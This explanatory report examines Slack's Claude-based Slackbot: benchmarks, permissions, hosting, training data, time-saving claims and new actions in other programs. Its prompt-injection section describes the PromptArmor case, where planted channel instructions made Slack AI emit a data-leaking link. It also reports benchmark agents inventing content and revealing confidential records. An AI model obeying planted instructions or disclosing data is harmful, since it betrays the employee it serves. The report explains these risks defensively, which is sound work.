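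The researchers tested 33 combinations of a model and the program that runs it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 80.3%, and Anthropic's best result was 73.7%, from Claude Fable 5.1. Three researchers who had not helped build the test, and who were allowed to use AI tools, averaged 84.5%. That average is uncertain because it comes from so few people, and its 95% confidence interval of 77% to 92% includes the best agent's score. The gap between the humans and Claude Fable 5.1 was wider on tasks that involved finding specific facts, where the humans averaged 91% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68%.

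Agents have clearly improved since 2025, but the change from 33 to 80 doesn't measure how much, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring. SlackBench is also a small workspace by company standards. HERB has about eleven times as many messages, and a large company's archive would be much bigger still.

Some of the old mistakes remain. Li and colleagues describe agents that, when asked for the last meeting between two people, found a meeting in one channel, checked the messages around it, and missed a later meeting mentioned in another channel. Some agents also treated plans as finished work. When asked what was in a section of a paper, an agent might invent the contents, although the team had only talked about writing it.

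Agents also scored about eight percentage points higher overall, on average, when the researchers let them open exported Slack files directly instead of using search tools. Agents with the files spent more of their effort reading whole conversations, while those with search tools relied heavily on searching for messages. Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, gained only one point overall from the files and did slightly worse at finding facts, but it cost 54% less to run this way.

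### What is not known about Slackbot

Slackbot was not among the 33 systems in SlackBench, and no public benchmark appears to have tested it. The results for Claude are only a rough guide to Slackbot's performance, because Li and colleagues ran Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with search tools they had written themselves. They also tested some models with Slack's official tools for outside agents and got similar or slightly better scores. But those tools are not the more thorough search that DeLanghe described, which might give Slackbot an advantage over the agents in the test. Slack could fairly easily show any such advantage by publishing a score.

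Slack has not said which version of Claude Slackbot uses, and Seaman's account of the rebuild mentions Claude without giving a version. SiliconANGLE noted at launch that Claude 4.5 Opus was then the most capable version, but did not report that Slackbot ran on it. The version makes a large difference. In SlackBench, with Claude Code running every model, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.5%, Opus 4.6 scored 41.7%, and Opus 5.5 scored 72.7%. The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers also affects the results. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.8% on a low setting and 67.6% on a high one. Slack could therefore make Slackbot's answers considerably better or worse while still accurately describing it as running on Claude.

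Slack has not published an error rate either, though its help page describes the kinds of mistakes Slackbot makes. A company could estimate the rate by writing a few dozen questions about its own past decisions, including some it later reversed and some it never made, and counting how many Slackbot answers correctly.

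## What protects the data, and where the protection can fail

An assistant that can search a whole company's messages could also show them to the wrong person. At launch, Salesforce (2026) promised that Slackbot "only surfaces information you are authorized to see" and that each employee's conversations with it stay private. Both promises hold in most situations, but not all.

### Permissions

Slackbot can technically reach everything in a company's workspace, including private channels and any outside sources the company has connected, but according to Slack, its answers use only what the person asking can open. Slack checks access at the time of the request, so someone who has left a private channel gets nothing from it. According to Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025), a change in access to files in other services takes effect with the employee's next question.

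The search software applies these rules before Claude receives any text, so Claude doesn't have to decide who may know what. In the 2025 paper *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang and colleagues at Salesforce tested AI agents that had to make this decision themselves. The researchers built a simulated company in Salesforce's software and gave the agents 19 kinds of sales, service and pricing tasks. They also made requests that the agents should have refused, such as for customers' private details or confidential company information. The agents could open the records, so only their own judgement could stop them from revealing confidential information, and they showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Telling them to protect sensitive information helped, but often made them worse at their ordinary tasks. The best agents completed only about 58% of the ordinary tasks when a single request contained everything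 they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask for missing details.

Models have improved greatly since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to how Claude would behave now, but they are still a good argument for Slack's design.

Slackbot's reliance on existing permissions also made the security review at Beast Industries quick, Luis Madrigal told VentureBeat. That is a good reason for a quick review if the company's permissions are set correctly, but many companies have permissions that are not.

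Suppose an HR manager accidentally put a salary spreadsheet in a public channel three years ago. Every employee has been able to open it since then, but nobody knew it was there. An employee who asks Slackbot what managers earn may now get the figures with a link to the file. This breaks no rule, and Slack's AI search never returns anything its regular search would not. But Slackbot is more likely to find the file because it tries several related searches for each question, while hardly anyone would have typed the right words into the regular search bar.

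The old protection was what Slack calls "security through obscurity", the hope that people won't find sensitive data if they don't know it exists. Slack acknowledges that AI systems inherit employees' overly broad access and process information on a much larger scale. Its main answer is that corrections to access take effect quickly, but this helps only after somebody notices that, for example, a spreadsheet is shared too widely.

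Companies on the Enterprise+ plan can also stop Slack's AI from reading particular channels, canvases and lists. The setting only blocks reading, so employees can still use Slackbot to post in a restricted channel, according to Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists*. Business+ customers do not get this setting and have to correct who the content is shared with, which is the better remedy because it also limits what people can find through ordinary search.

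Salesforce's second promise, about private conversations, also needs qualifying. Salesforce's *Slackbot, the AI teammate for everyone* says interactions are not "visible to anyone else", but Slack tells IT departments that during a security investigation they can find out "exactly who asked what of AI systems". Employees should therefore assume that their conversations are private from colleagues but not from their employer.

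### Answers that a whole channel can read

Slackbot began as a private panel, but employees can now also tag it in a channel. This creates a new problem because people reading the answer may have different permissions from the person who asked.

Suppose Marta, a sales director, shares a channel with 30 colleagues. She can see in Salesforce how large a discount the company has offered a customer, but most of the others can't. She tags Slackbot and asks how the deal is going.

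Under Salesforce's documented rule, an agent never shows data in a channel unless the employee using it has permission to see that data. Marta has permission, so the rule allows Slackbot to mention the discount, and all 30 colleagues can read it. If a junior colleague had asked the same question, Slackbot would have had to leave the discount out. The rule prevents people from using Slackbot to get around their own permissions, but it doesn't protect the data from everyone else in the channel.

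For Slack messages, the documented rule appears to be stricter. According to Slack, a tagged Slackbot draws on the public channels that the person asking can access. Any full member of a workspace can open its public channels, so an answer based only on those contains nothing that full members couldn't have looked up. But a guest, such as a contractor who can open only two channels, might read an answer that draws on a third, unless Slack blocks Slackbot in channels with guests. Slack's wording also doesn't expressly rule out answers that draw on private channels. An administrator could check by posting a harmless invented fact in a private channel and asking Slackbot about it in a public one.

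Other companies that sell assistants for Slack have had to deal with the same problem:

- Glean, the workplace search company, lets administrators choose what an agent's public replies may draw on. They can use a set of sources that an administrator has selected or the permissions of the person asking, as Glean's *Enable Public Mode* explains.
- Workato, which sells automation software, warns in Workato's *Channel support* that everyone in a channel may see what its assistant retrieves. It leaves customers to choose sources that suit the audience.

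It would be safest to use only what every member of the channel can open. But in a channel of several hundred people, that would leave little beyond public channels and widely shared files, and Marta would get no useful answer about the deal. Glean's selected sources are a reasonable compromise, but somebody has to keep the selection up to date.

Employees can create the same exposure without tagging Slackbot. Slack encourages them to share Slackbot's private answers in team channels, where everyone can see the data. Here, though, the employee can read the answer before sharing it. Stanford University's IT department advises staff to verify Slack's AI output before sharing it widely, and they could check for confidential details at the same time.

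Once an answer is in a message or canvas, it follows that location's access rules and can outlast the messages it came from. Slack keeps its daily recaps for 90 days, but removes a recap sooner if the company deletes messages used in it. A channel summary that an automated workflow posts or saves in a canvas stays for as long as the company's retention settings allow, according to Slack. A company with strict deletion rules therefore needs to consider summaries as well as the original messages.

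### Where Claude runs

When Slack started building its AI features, most companies sent their requests directly to the model makers' services. Slack explained that it could not do this because its FedRAMP approval did not allow it to send customer data outside the systems it controls. It also wanted to guarantee that no outside company could keep the data or train on it.

Slack brought the models to its data by having Amazon host them in what Slack calls an "escrow VPC". A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a section of a cloud provider's network that is closed off from other customers. Like the third party in an ordinary escrow, Amazon holds the model so that Slack can use it without seeing its inner workings, and the model's maker never has access to Slack's customer data. When an employee asks Slackbot a question, the text goes to a copy of Claude inside this network, and Anthropic does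 not receive it.

Slack also sets up the models without outbound network access, so they can't send anything to their makers. According to Slack, a model may hold data in a cache, a short-term store that speeds up processing, but it can't save the data to a disk or database.

These measures protect customers from the model's maker. They don't hide anything from Slack, which holds the messages and runs the searches. They also don't cover everything Slackbot can now do. The model can't reach the internet, but the software that carries out its tool calls can. If Slackbot creates a design in Figma or a ticket in Jira, the text of the request has to go to the company that runs that program. Salesforce also advertises that Slackbot can bring in other agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's own Claude app. Slack's hosting promise applies to its "native" AI features, which don't include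 those agents.

A question that Slackbot answers with Claude stays inside Slack's network, but the same question to Anthropic's Claude app in Slack goes to Anthropic. An employee could easily miss the difference. A company that approved Slackbot because of how it is hosted should review each connected program and agent separately.

### What Slack trains on customers' data

In May 2024 a viral post suggested that Slack was using customers' data to train Slack AI. The post was wrong, according to *Slack's data privacy* from Stanford UIT. Slack denied the claim on 17 May and then rewrote its privacy principles.

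The confusion arose because Slack did use other, older kinds of machine learning to recommend channels, suggest emoji and rank search results. TechCrunch reported at the time that Slack included customers in this by default, and that a company had to email Slack to opt out. Administrators and privacy specialists had good reason to object, since an email address buried in a policy is a poor way to ask for consent. But the risk was much smaller than the post implied, because a recommendation model can't write out somebody's private message.

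Slack still trains models such as the one that recommends channels, which learns from whether people join the channels it suggests. To keep this model separate from customers' messages, Slack gives it numerical scores for how similar two topics are. The scores come from outside models that have not trained on Slack messages. Slack does not count the remaining information as customer data.

Slack tells users on its product page that "your data is never used to train AI". This is true only if "your data" excludes records of which channels someone joins, which most people would probably count as their data. Slack's narrower promise about large language models is more accurate and covers the more serious risk.

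### Prompt injection

Permissions and private hosting keep data away from people who shouldn't have it, but prompt injection can make an assistant act against the interests of the employee using it.

The model receives everything in its context window as one long text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read. If a message or file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This can happen without any mistake by the employee, who may never see the sentence. Permissions don't help much because the assistant uses the employee's own access, which an attacker wouldn't otherwise have.

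In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that someone with an account in a workspace could use the earlier Slack AI to obtain private data without needing access to it, by posting instructions in a public channel. When another employee asked Slack AI about their own private messages, the search could return both the private information and the attacker's instructions. Slack AI could then produce a misleading link that would send the information to the attacker if the employee clicked it.

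Slack at first told PromptArmor that its evidence was insufficient, and that members were meant to be able to search messages in public channels. Slack was right about search, but the problem was what the model did with such a message after finding it. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack released a fix. It said the weakness applied only in "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

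The new Slackbot has more protection. Its current Slack AI Guardrails include safety instructions to the model, checks on the format of its output, and filtering of web addresses to prevent phishing (tricking people into giving away information). The filtering is aimed at the kind of link PromptArmor used. Slack also lists "context engineering", meaning care over what text the model receives and how, as a way to reduce the risk of prompt injection, though no known method removes that risk entirely.

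A further layer, the content safety filters, has three settings:

| Setting | What the filters are meant to block |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Everything under Default, plus profiling of particular employees, such as by performance |
| Default | Prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity |
| None | Nothing, though the other guardrails stay on |

Administrators may choose None because the filters sometimes block legitimate work, such as a security team's search for information about attacks, but this also turns off the filter for prompt attacks. Slack says Slackbot will decline to name someone's most unproductive coworker, but only the Maximum setting includes the filter designed for such questions. A company worried about managers using Slackbot to judge their staff therefore can't rely on Default.

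The more important limit is that the filters, as Slack describes them, analyse "user queries", the text that employees type. This helps against an employee who tries to get Slackbot to break its rules. But in the PromptArmor case, the employee's question was innocent and the harmful text was in the search results. Protection against such text has to come mostly from context engineering, which Slack doesn't explain in its guide, and from checks on the answer. Even a perfect filter for web addresses would not catch planted text that only makes Slackbot give a wrong answer.

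The amount of text from strangers that Slackbot may read is also growing. Slack pointed out in 2024 that an attacker needed an account in the same workspace, which ruled out most people. Slackbot can now search the web if administrators allow it, and in September 2026 Slack let administrators connect Gmail for an entire company at once, so employees no longer had to do it themselves. The Gmail connection makes Slackbot more useful, but because anyone can email an employee, it also gives outsiders a way to put text where Slackbot may read it.

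### Approval before Slackbot acts

If a planted instruction gets past the other protections, the employee may still be able to stop it. Before Slackbot changes anything in an outside system, it shows the proposed action in the conversation and waits for the employee to confirm. Slack says Slackbot also asks for confirmation before adding to a shared canvas.

Slack's product page promises human approval for every action, "so nothing runs without your say". But Salesforce's guide for software architects makes an exception for actions that "permissions or policy have pre-authorized". Administrators should rely on that guide and find out which actions their company has already allowed.

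Approval works best against actions that are obviously wrong. An employee who asked for a summary would notice a request to email a customer list to a stranger. A wrong fact is harder to notice. If Lena, who got the outdated marketing budget from Slackbot, asked it to enter the figure in a planning system, the approval prompt would show $400,000, and Lena would have no reason to refuse. People also get used to approving requests, especially if the first fifty were all fine. And since approval applies to changes, Slackbot can search an employee's private messages without asking each time.

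Slack has been moving towards fewer interruptions for routine work. On 18 November 2026 it introduced Slackbot tasks that start when something happens in Slack, such as a new message or an emoji reaction. It argued that recurring work shouldn't depend on "someone sitting by to click 'approve'", according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Slack Release Notes* (2026). The same release made Workflow Builder, Slack's tool for automating processes, stricter. When someone adds an AI step to a workflow, the tool automatically adds a review step after it, so a person can correct the text before it goes to a program such as Jira or Google Sheets.

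The review step is a better safeguard than a plain confirmation button because the reviewer sees the actual text and can change it. Tasks that start by themselves are riskier. If such a task uses its creator's permissions, as Slackbot normally does, someone else's message could trigger work with the creator's access while the creator isn't watching. Drafting a reply for someone to read later does little harm even if it goes wrong, but a company should be much slower to pre-approve tasks that send messages outside the company or change customer records.

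## How much time Slackbot saves

Companies accept those risks mainly to save their employees time. Salesforce's figures for its own staff work out to a little over three hours saved per user each week. That would be worthwhile, but it is far less than the "up to 20 hours" in Salesforce's publicity, and it is probably based on employees' own estimates.

### What Salesforce reported about its own staff

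Salesforce employees had used the new Slackbot for two months before its release, according to *Salesforce Bids to Make Copilots Cool Again with Its 'All-New' Slackbot* (Mitchell, 2026). TechRepublic's *Salesforce’s AI Assistant Slackbot Gets General Release* (2026) reports that over 53,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, about two thirds, had tried it by then. Salesforce said that 80% of those who tried Slackbot kept using it, and that satisfaction reached 96%, the highest for any AI feature Slack had released. In February, Seaman said that more than 42,000 employees were saving a combined 138,000 hours a week, worth $6.4 million.

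The 42,000 is about 80% of 53,000, so it probably includes everyone who tried Slackbot and kept using it, though they may not all have used it every week. *Slackbot Gets a Glow-Up* reported that Salesforce gave a figure of 25,000 weekly active users at the January briefing, less than a third of its staff.

Salesforce's later publicity blurs these distinctions. The January figure of 80% was for people who kept using Slackbot, but Slack's *How Salesforce Built the AI Agent 85,000+ Employees Can’t Live Without* says 80% use it "every single day". It also says more than 85,000 employees use it daily. The two claims can't both be true, because together they imply that Slackbot has about 106,000 users inside Salesforce, which is more people than work there. The January figures are more believable.

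The satisfaction score is hard to interpret because Salesforce has not said how many people answered or what it asked them. If it surveyed only current users, the score leaves out everyone who gave up on Slackbot, and they presumably liked it less.

### Three hours or twenty?

A weekly saving of 138,000 hours across 42,000 users is about 3.3 hours each, or 40 minutes per working day. Ryan Gavin of Slack told reporters in January that teams were saving around five hours a week. The two figures may reflect the same savings, because 138,000 hours divided among only the 25,000 weekly users is 5.5 hours each.

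Twenty hours is half a normal working week, and few people can be saving that much. Salesforce gave the range as two to 20 hours. If every user saved at least two hours and the average was 3.3, no more than about 7% could have saved the full 20, even if everyone else saved exactly two. Salesforce has nevertheless applied the figure to larger and larger groups:

| Where the claim appeared | Who saves "up to 20 hours" a week |
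|---|---|
| Gavin at the January briefing | Some individuals |
| Seaman's February article | The top adopters in sales |
| Salesforce's announcement of new features that spring | Teams |
| Slack's account of its use at Salesforce | More than 85,000 employees |

Salesforce's spring announcement, *Meet the new Slack*, does not say whether the twenty hours for "teams" is per member or for the whole team. Twenty hours shared by a team of six would be 3.3 hours each, which happens to match the average, but most readers would not interpret the figure that way.

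Seaman also did not say what period the $6.4 million covers. If it is a weekly figure, each hour saved is worth about $46, equivalent to a salary of roughly $96,000 a year, which is plausible for a software company. If it is a yearly figure, each hour is worth less than a dollar. The weekly reading therefore fits best, but it would make Slackbot worth more than $330 million a year to Salesforce, a figure the company has never advertised. *Meet the new Slack* describes the $6.4 million as value "already" generated, which sounds like a running total, but a running total should have grown, and Salesforce still gave about $6 million on a later page. Until Salesforce explains the $6.4 million, it is too unclear to use in a business case.

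By May, the estimate of hours saved had fallen. Robin Washington, Salesforce's chief operating and financial officer, told investors that Slackbot was producing 3.8 million hours of annualized productivity gains, according to Zacks' *CRM Q1 Earnings Call Turns on AI and H2 Growth*. That is about 73,000 hours a week, roughly half of February's figure. Salesforce may have begun measuring more strictly, or employees may have been saving less time.

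The time of year could also explain part of the drop. ITPro reported that Salesforce staff were using Slackbot to write their annual self-assessments in the weeks before the launch, and that Gavin said it saved hours on the task. Because the assessments are annual, those savings wouldn't recur in May. If Salesforce collected the February estimate during review season, it was wrong to present that estimate as describing an ordinary week.

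TechRepublic gave another figure, a projected saving of 500,000 hours a year from Salesforce's internal use of AI. At the February rate, Slackbot alone would save more than that in less than four weeks, so the two estimates must use different methods or cover different work.

### How Salesforce measured the hours

Salesforce has not published how it calculated the 138,000 hours. TechRepublic wrote that employees "reported" saving between two and 20 hours, which suggests a survey. If it was a survey, the total would be an average of employees' guesses multiplied by the number of users.

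People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed how large the error can be. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but people have not become any better at estimating how much time AI saves them.

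Estimates of this kind can also leave out the time lost through using the tool. An employee who gets a meeting brief in 20 seconds may forget the ten minutes spent checking it, or two earlier requests that produced nothing useful. An error may also take up someone else's time. If Lena plans a campaign around the $400,000 budget that Slackbot wrongly gave her, she still counts ten minutes saved, even though the finance department has to sort out the mistake weeks later.

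It is also hard to decide what counts as a saving. One pilot customer, a large media company, had Slackbot analyse two busy scheduling channels to find which locations cancelled most often. Its director of product and operations said the job would once have taken an employee weeks. That may be right, but if nobody would have spent weeks on it, the company gained a useful analysis and saved no time. Counting the analysis as hours saved would then wrongly suggest that staff have weeks free for other work.

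Salesforce also has not described a comparison group. Its engineers had Claude Code and other staff had more than 20 specialised Agentforce agents in Slack, so employees may have credited Slackbot with time that another tool saved. Comparing similar employees with and without Slackbot over the same weeks would have separated its effect from that of the other tools.

### What the pilot customers said

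Salesforce's January announcement included two estimates from customers. The head of marketing for Beast Games at Beast Industries reported saving 90 minutes a day "at bare minimum". Mollie Bodensteiner, who runs operations at the travel company Engine, estimated about 30 minutes a day, mostly from switching between programs less often. Over a five-day week, these come to 7.5 and 2.5 hours. The Salesforce average is much closer to Bodensteiner's estimate.

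In its spring announcement, Salesforce wrote that some customers' employees were saving "up to 90 minutes a day". In January, it had given 90 minutes as the minimum. The figure is more useful as a maximum, because it came from individuals Salesforce chose to quote. The company selected them from an unknown number of pilot users and had no reason to include anyone who found Slackbot a waste of time.

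Engine later said that its sales representatives as a group spent 40% less time on research, according to Salesforce's *How Engine and Asymbl Are Putting Slackbot to Work*. This is a better kind of claim because it concerns one defined task that a company could time before and after adopting Slackbot. Engine did not say how long the research had taken or how it measured the change. For a representative who used to spend five hours a week on research, a 40% cut would save two hours.

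### The case for believing that Slackbot helps

Employees' use of Slackbot is better evidence of whether it saves time than their estimates are. Two thirds of Salesforce's staff tried it within about two months, and most of them kept using it. People often try new tools, particularly ones their own company makes, but busy people usually stop using a tool that takes more time than it saves.

Keenan's claim that this happened with no internal marketing or training campaigns is somewhat overstated. Salesforce had a Slack channel called Slackademy with prompts and training modules, its HR department distributed prompts for the self-assessments, and leaders asked employees to share how they used Slackbot. The company attributes 73% of internal adoption to this kind of sharing. Still, recommendations from colleagues are a reasonable sign that a product is useful, and encouragement alone doesn't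 explain why people kept using it.

Kate Crotty, who studies users at Salesforce, found that employees who got an imperfect answer often assumed they had asked the wrong question. People who blame themselves for a tool's mistakes may rate it more highly than it deserves.

Use outside Salesforce is more persuasive evidence, because customers' employees have no loyalty to the product. On its August earnings call, Salesforce (2026) reported one million active Slackbot users, up 150% on the previous quarter, which implies about 400,000 a quarter earlier. Benioff said Slackbot reached a million five months after launch, although the call took place seven months after launch. He did not say whether "active" meant daily, weekly or monthly.

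Part of the growth probably came from wider availability. In April, Salesforce began giving users on Slack's Free and Pro plans a limited number of conversations with Slackbot, which VentureBeat described as a way to get them to upgrade, so some of the million may have just been trying the limited version. Tens of millions of people use Slack every day, so a million is no more than about 5% of them. The growth was fast for a new feature, but most people who could see Slackbot's icon were not using it regularly.

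The million users are also not all necessarily paying customers, since a person on the Free plan may use Slackbot without paying, and a company on Business+ or Enterprise+ may pay for it without anyone using it. Salesforce does not report Slackbot's revenue separately but includes it in Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, which had passed $1.5 billion by August, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026). Salesforce's official results link the rise in Slackbot users to Slack's fastest quarterly growth in new orders since the acquisition, but the two could have risen together for other reasons, such as the number of AI companies buying Slack.

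Another figure of one million is easy to confuse with this one. In May, Salesforce (2026) told investors that "Slack MCP", Slack's connection through the Model Context Protocol, had gained a million users in six weeks. If the August growth rate is right, Slackbot had only about 400,000 users around then, so the May figure must count something else. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Benioff spoke in December of "incredible acceleration" in the use of Salesforce's AI products, but that covers all of them and doesn't show how use of Slackbot changed.

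### Controlled studies of similar assistants

There appears to be no controlled trial of Slackbot, but researchers have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which does much the same work in email, documents and meetings. The best evidence comes from Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They ran a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies and chose at random who got Copilot. Because the choice was random, keen users were no more likely to get it than sceptics, and other changes at the companies affected both groups.

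The researchers used records of what people did in Microsoft's programs instead of asking them to remember. About 80% of the workers who were offered Copilot used it. In the second half of the experiment, those users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours than they would have without it. The researchers detected no change in the number or kinds of tasks people did.

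Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which would have welcomed a bigger effect, so they are unlikely to have deliberately underestimated the savings at two hours. That result makes Slackbot's 3.3 hours look possible, if a little high. The comparison is loose because the trial measured the change in one activity, while 3.3 hours is probably an estimate across all of someone's work. Nothing in the trial supports typical savings close to 20 hours.

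Estimates of time saved depend heavily on how they are measured, as the British government's trials of Copilot show. In the last months of 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or a little over two hours a week. The Department for Business and Trade examined its own pilot of 1,000 licences more closely. It gave most of the licences to volunteers, asked users to keep diaries, and observed people with and without Copilot doing the same tasks.

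The department's evaluation, published in 2025, found that 72% of users were satisfied. In the observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although they saved very little time on emails. They made presentation slides faster but worse. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, even though the diaries had recorded time savings on data analysis. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved was making people more productive. Copilot may still have raised productivity, since a three-month pilot made up mainly of volunteers could easily miss a modest effect. But the pilot had high satisfaction and reported time savings, the two kinds of evidence Salesforce relies on, without being able to show higher productivity.

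These studies tested a different product running on models from 2024 or earlier. Slackbot now uses much better models, and it searches years of company conversations, where a good answer might save more time than a drafted email. But assistants still make many of their mistakes when finding the right message. The older trials don't show whether the gains outweigh those mistakes.

A large customer could run its own trial to measure how much time Slackbot saves. Demetri Salvaggio, who runs customer experience and operations at Engine, advises companies to define "better" before they turn anything on, and then measure it. Enterprise+ administrators can give Slackbot to some groups and not others, so they could take similar sales teams and randomly choose half to wait two months for it. They could then compare how long each group took to answer customers' questions and check a sample of the answers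 for mistakes. The teams would need to be fairly separate, because if those with Slackbot posted its answers in channels that everyone read, the waiting teams would benefit too, and the trial would underestimate how much Slackbot helps.

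## March to September 2026: Slackbot begins to act in other programs

When Salesforce first estimated how much time Slackbot saved, Slackbot could find a deal and draft an email about it, but the employee still had to update the deal and send the email. On 31 March 2026 Salesforce announced more than 30 features, many of them meant to let Slackbot do these remaining steps. By September Slackbot could change customer records, make slides and carry out tasks in other companies' programs. Adding these abilities took most of the year because few of the features were ready when Salesforce announced them.

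### What Slack announced and when it arrived

Slack (2026) presented the features through one imaginary working day, almost entirely in the present tense. Some reporters took this to mean that the features were already available. The Next Web's *Salesforce gives Slackbot 30 new AI powers* (2026) described them as "live now" for Business+ and Enterprise+ customers. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce transforms Slackbot into the ultimate work assistant* (2026) correctly reported that many would arrive over the coming months. A month later, Slack published a roadmap with 21 features that it still had to release or finish rolling out.

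The table compares that roadmap with the dates in Slack's later release notes. The date for web search comes from a Slack post quoted in The Tech Outlook's *Slack announces multiple AI capabilities for Slackbot* (2026). Slack's *The AI that knows your work and organization* (2026) gives the June date, and Releasebot's *Slack Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the August announcement.

| Feature | Target in the April roadmap | Release |
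|---|---|---|
| Skills, scheduled tasks, actions inside Slack | Already rolling out | From late April |
| Emails and calendar events | Already available | By 29 April, on Enterprise plans |
| Web search | May–June | From 28 May |
| Changes to Salesforce records | May–June | 29 May |
| Memory, voice input, MCP client | May–June | 24 June |
| Slides | May–June | 29 July |
| Image generation | Third or fourth quarter | 29 July |
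| Deep research | May–June | 26 August |
| Tasks that start after an event | May–June | October–November |
| Slackbot outside the Slack window | Third or fourth quarter | October |
| Notes from any meeting | Third or fourth quarter | Apparently none by the end of November |
| Directing Agentforce agents | May–June | Still "soon" in October |

Slack kept to its targets fairly well for a software company, but its summaries are not always reliable on dates. In June it wrote that Slackbot could create Salesforce records as of April, but the release notes list the feature in May.

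Slack's statements about tasks that start automatically are more confusing. Its October release notes gave the example of Slackbot starting work when a deal moves to a new stage in Salesforce. But according to Releasebot, on 18 November only events in Slack itself could start such tasks, and Salesforce and calendar triggers were "coming next".

### Skills and memory

A skill is a saved set of instructions for a repeated task. It specifies what information Slackbot needs, which steps to follow and what the result should look like. Users can write their own in a canvas and share them, or start from Slack's library. One of Slack's skills reads the channel for a technical incident and writes a review with a timeline, the cause and follow-up actions. Seaman suggested in ITPro's *Slackbot just got a big update with MCP and desktop access* that a company could give all its sales representatives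 the same method for updating their forecasts.

VentureBeat reported that Slackbot can recognise a request that matches a skill and apply it, so users don't have to remember the skill's name. Shared skills help people who are not good at writing instructions for an AI model, because one colleague can work out a good set for everybody. They can also spread mistakes. If a shared forecasting skill counts deals that have slipped into the next quarter, every representative's forecast will be too high, although the company will have only one set of instructions to correct.

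In August Slack added skill sets, which bundle up to 25 skills, and a dashboard that shows administrators which skills people use. An IT department could give new employees a set for helpdesk requests, and they would automatically get any skill the department added to it later.

Memory lets Slackbot carry information from one conversation to the next. Slack says Slackbot draws on the channels people use and the decisions their teams make, as well as what they tell it directly. According to Salesforce's training course *See What's New*, Slackbot learns "passively" and needs no setup. As a result, employees may not know what Slackbot has stored or whether it is still true. Someone who moves from marketing to finance, for example, might keep getting answers suited to the old job.

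Seaman told VentureBeat that users could erase their stored preferences by asking Slackbot, and that Slack had no plans to show them to administrators. Slack could still decide to show them later, and either way, employers can investigate what someone has asked Slackbot.

### Meetings, the screen and voice

The meeting feature that Slack announced in March uses the audio on an employee's computer, so it can take notes on Zoom and Google Meet calls as well as Slack's own. The employee has to start it. Slackbot then summarises the decisions and tasks and can update Salesforce. Since September, a narrower version has been available in Slack CRM, Slack's simple customer-records system for small businesses. It produces summaries and action items from meetings with people outside the company, and users can turn the items into Salesforce tasks. Slack says this version works only with Google Calendar.

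Seaman told VentureBeat that Slackbot's screen-reading feature could not watch the desktop by itself, and that users had to take a screenshot and share it. Slackbot could already read an uploaded picture of a dashboard in January, so the feature was mostly a quicker way of doing the same thing. The Next Web made it sound more intrusive than it was, writing that Slack was asking users to give an AI agent "persistent visibility into their computer".

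From late April Slackbot could also use whatever the employee had open in Slack, such as a customer record, without a screenshot. In October Slack released Slackbot Mini, a small floating window that employees can open over other programs. Slack describes it in the release notes as a way to reach Slackbot from a document or a call, and doesn't mention reading the screen there.

In June, Slack added dictation, which lets employees speak a request to Slackbot instead of typing it. Two-way voice chat is harder to build. Seaman said in March that Slack was working on it, and in September, at the time of Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, *You'll soon be able to talk to Slack* (Moore, 2026) still described it as coming. Slack's release notes for October and November don't list it.

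### How Slackbot uses another program's tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that makes it practical for Slackbot to act in many programs, because Slack's engineers don't need to write and maintain a separate connection to each one. The company behind a program sets up a server that offers the program's functions as tools, and any AI program with an MCP client can use them.

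Slack uses the protocol in both directions. It has run a server through which outside assistants, such as Claude and Perplexity, can search and post in Slack, and in June it gave Slackbot a client. From what Slack has published for developers and administrators, a request goes through these steps:

1. **The server lists its tools.** An administrator installs an app that has an MCP server, and Slackbot retrieves the list. Each entry describes what a tool does and what information it needs. Slack says that most apps offer read tools, which look things up, and write tools, which create or change something.
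2. **Slackbot chooses a tool.** Claude compares the employee's request with the descriptions and fills in the information the tool needs, such as a customer's name.
3. **The employee signs in, if necessary.** Many programs use OAuth, a system in which people sign in with the program itself and Slack receives a limited key instead of their password. Slackbot also works with servers that recognise a person's Slack identity, and with servers that give everyone the same response and need no sign-in, according to Slack (2026).
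4. **The employee approves any change.** Slackbot normally shows what it is about to do and waits for confirmation.
5. **The tool runs and returns a result.** This might be a record, a link or an error message. Claude reads it and either answers the employee or calls another tool.

The fifth step makes longer jobs possible because Claude can use one program's result in its request to the next. Slackbot uses the same loop for searches, but here the tools can make changes.

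### Updating a deal and sending the contract

Suppose Tomas, a sales representative, has just finished a call with a customer, Brightwater. He types, "Brightwater will renew for $45,000. Update the deal and send them the contract."

Slackbot first looks up Brightwater in Salesforce and finds two open deals, a renewal at $48,000 and a purchase of extra licences at $15,000. The word "renew" indicates the renewal. Slackbot drafts a change to the amount and shows Tomas a preview with the old and new figures. When he approves it, Salesforce saves the change, and the company's audit log records it.

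Next, Slackbot uses Docusign, a service for signing contracts online. Tomas hasn't used it through Slackbot before, so he signs in. Slackbot chooses the renewal template, enters the price of $45,000, and takes the signer's name and email address from the customer record. Tomas checks these details and approves. Docusign sends the contract and returns a link, which Slackbot includes in its reply.

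Although Tomas wouldn't notice the difference, only the Docusign half of this invented example needs the MCP client. Slackbot's ability to change Salesforce records came in a separate release in May, and administrators can decide which types of record it may change, according to Slack.
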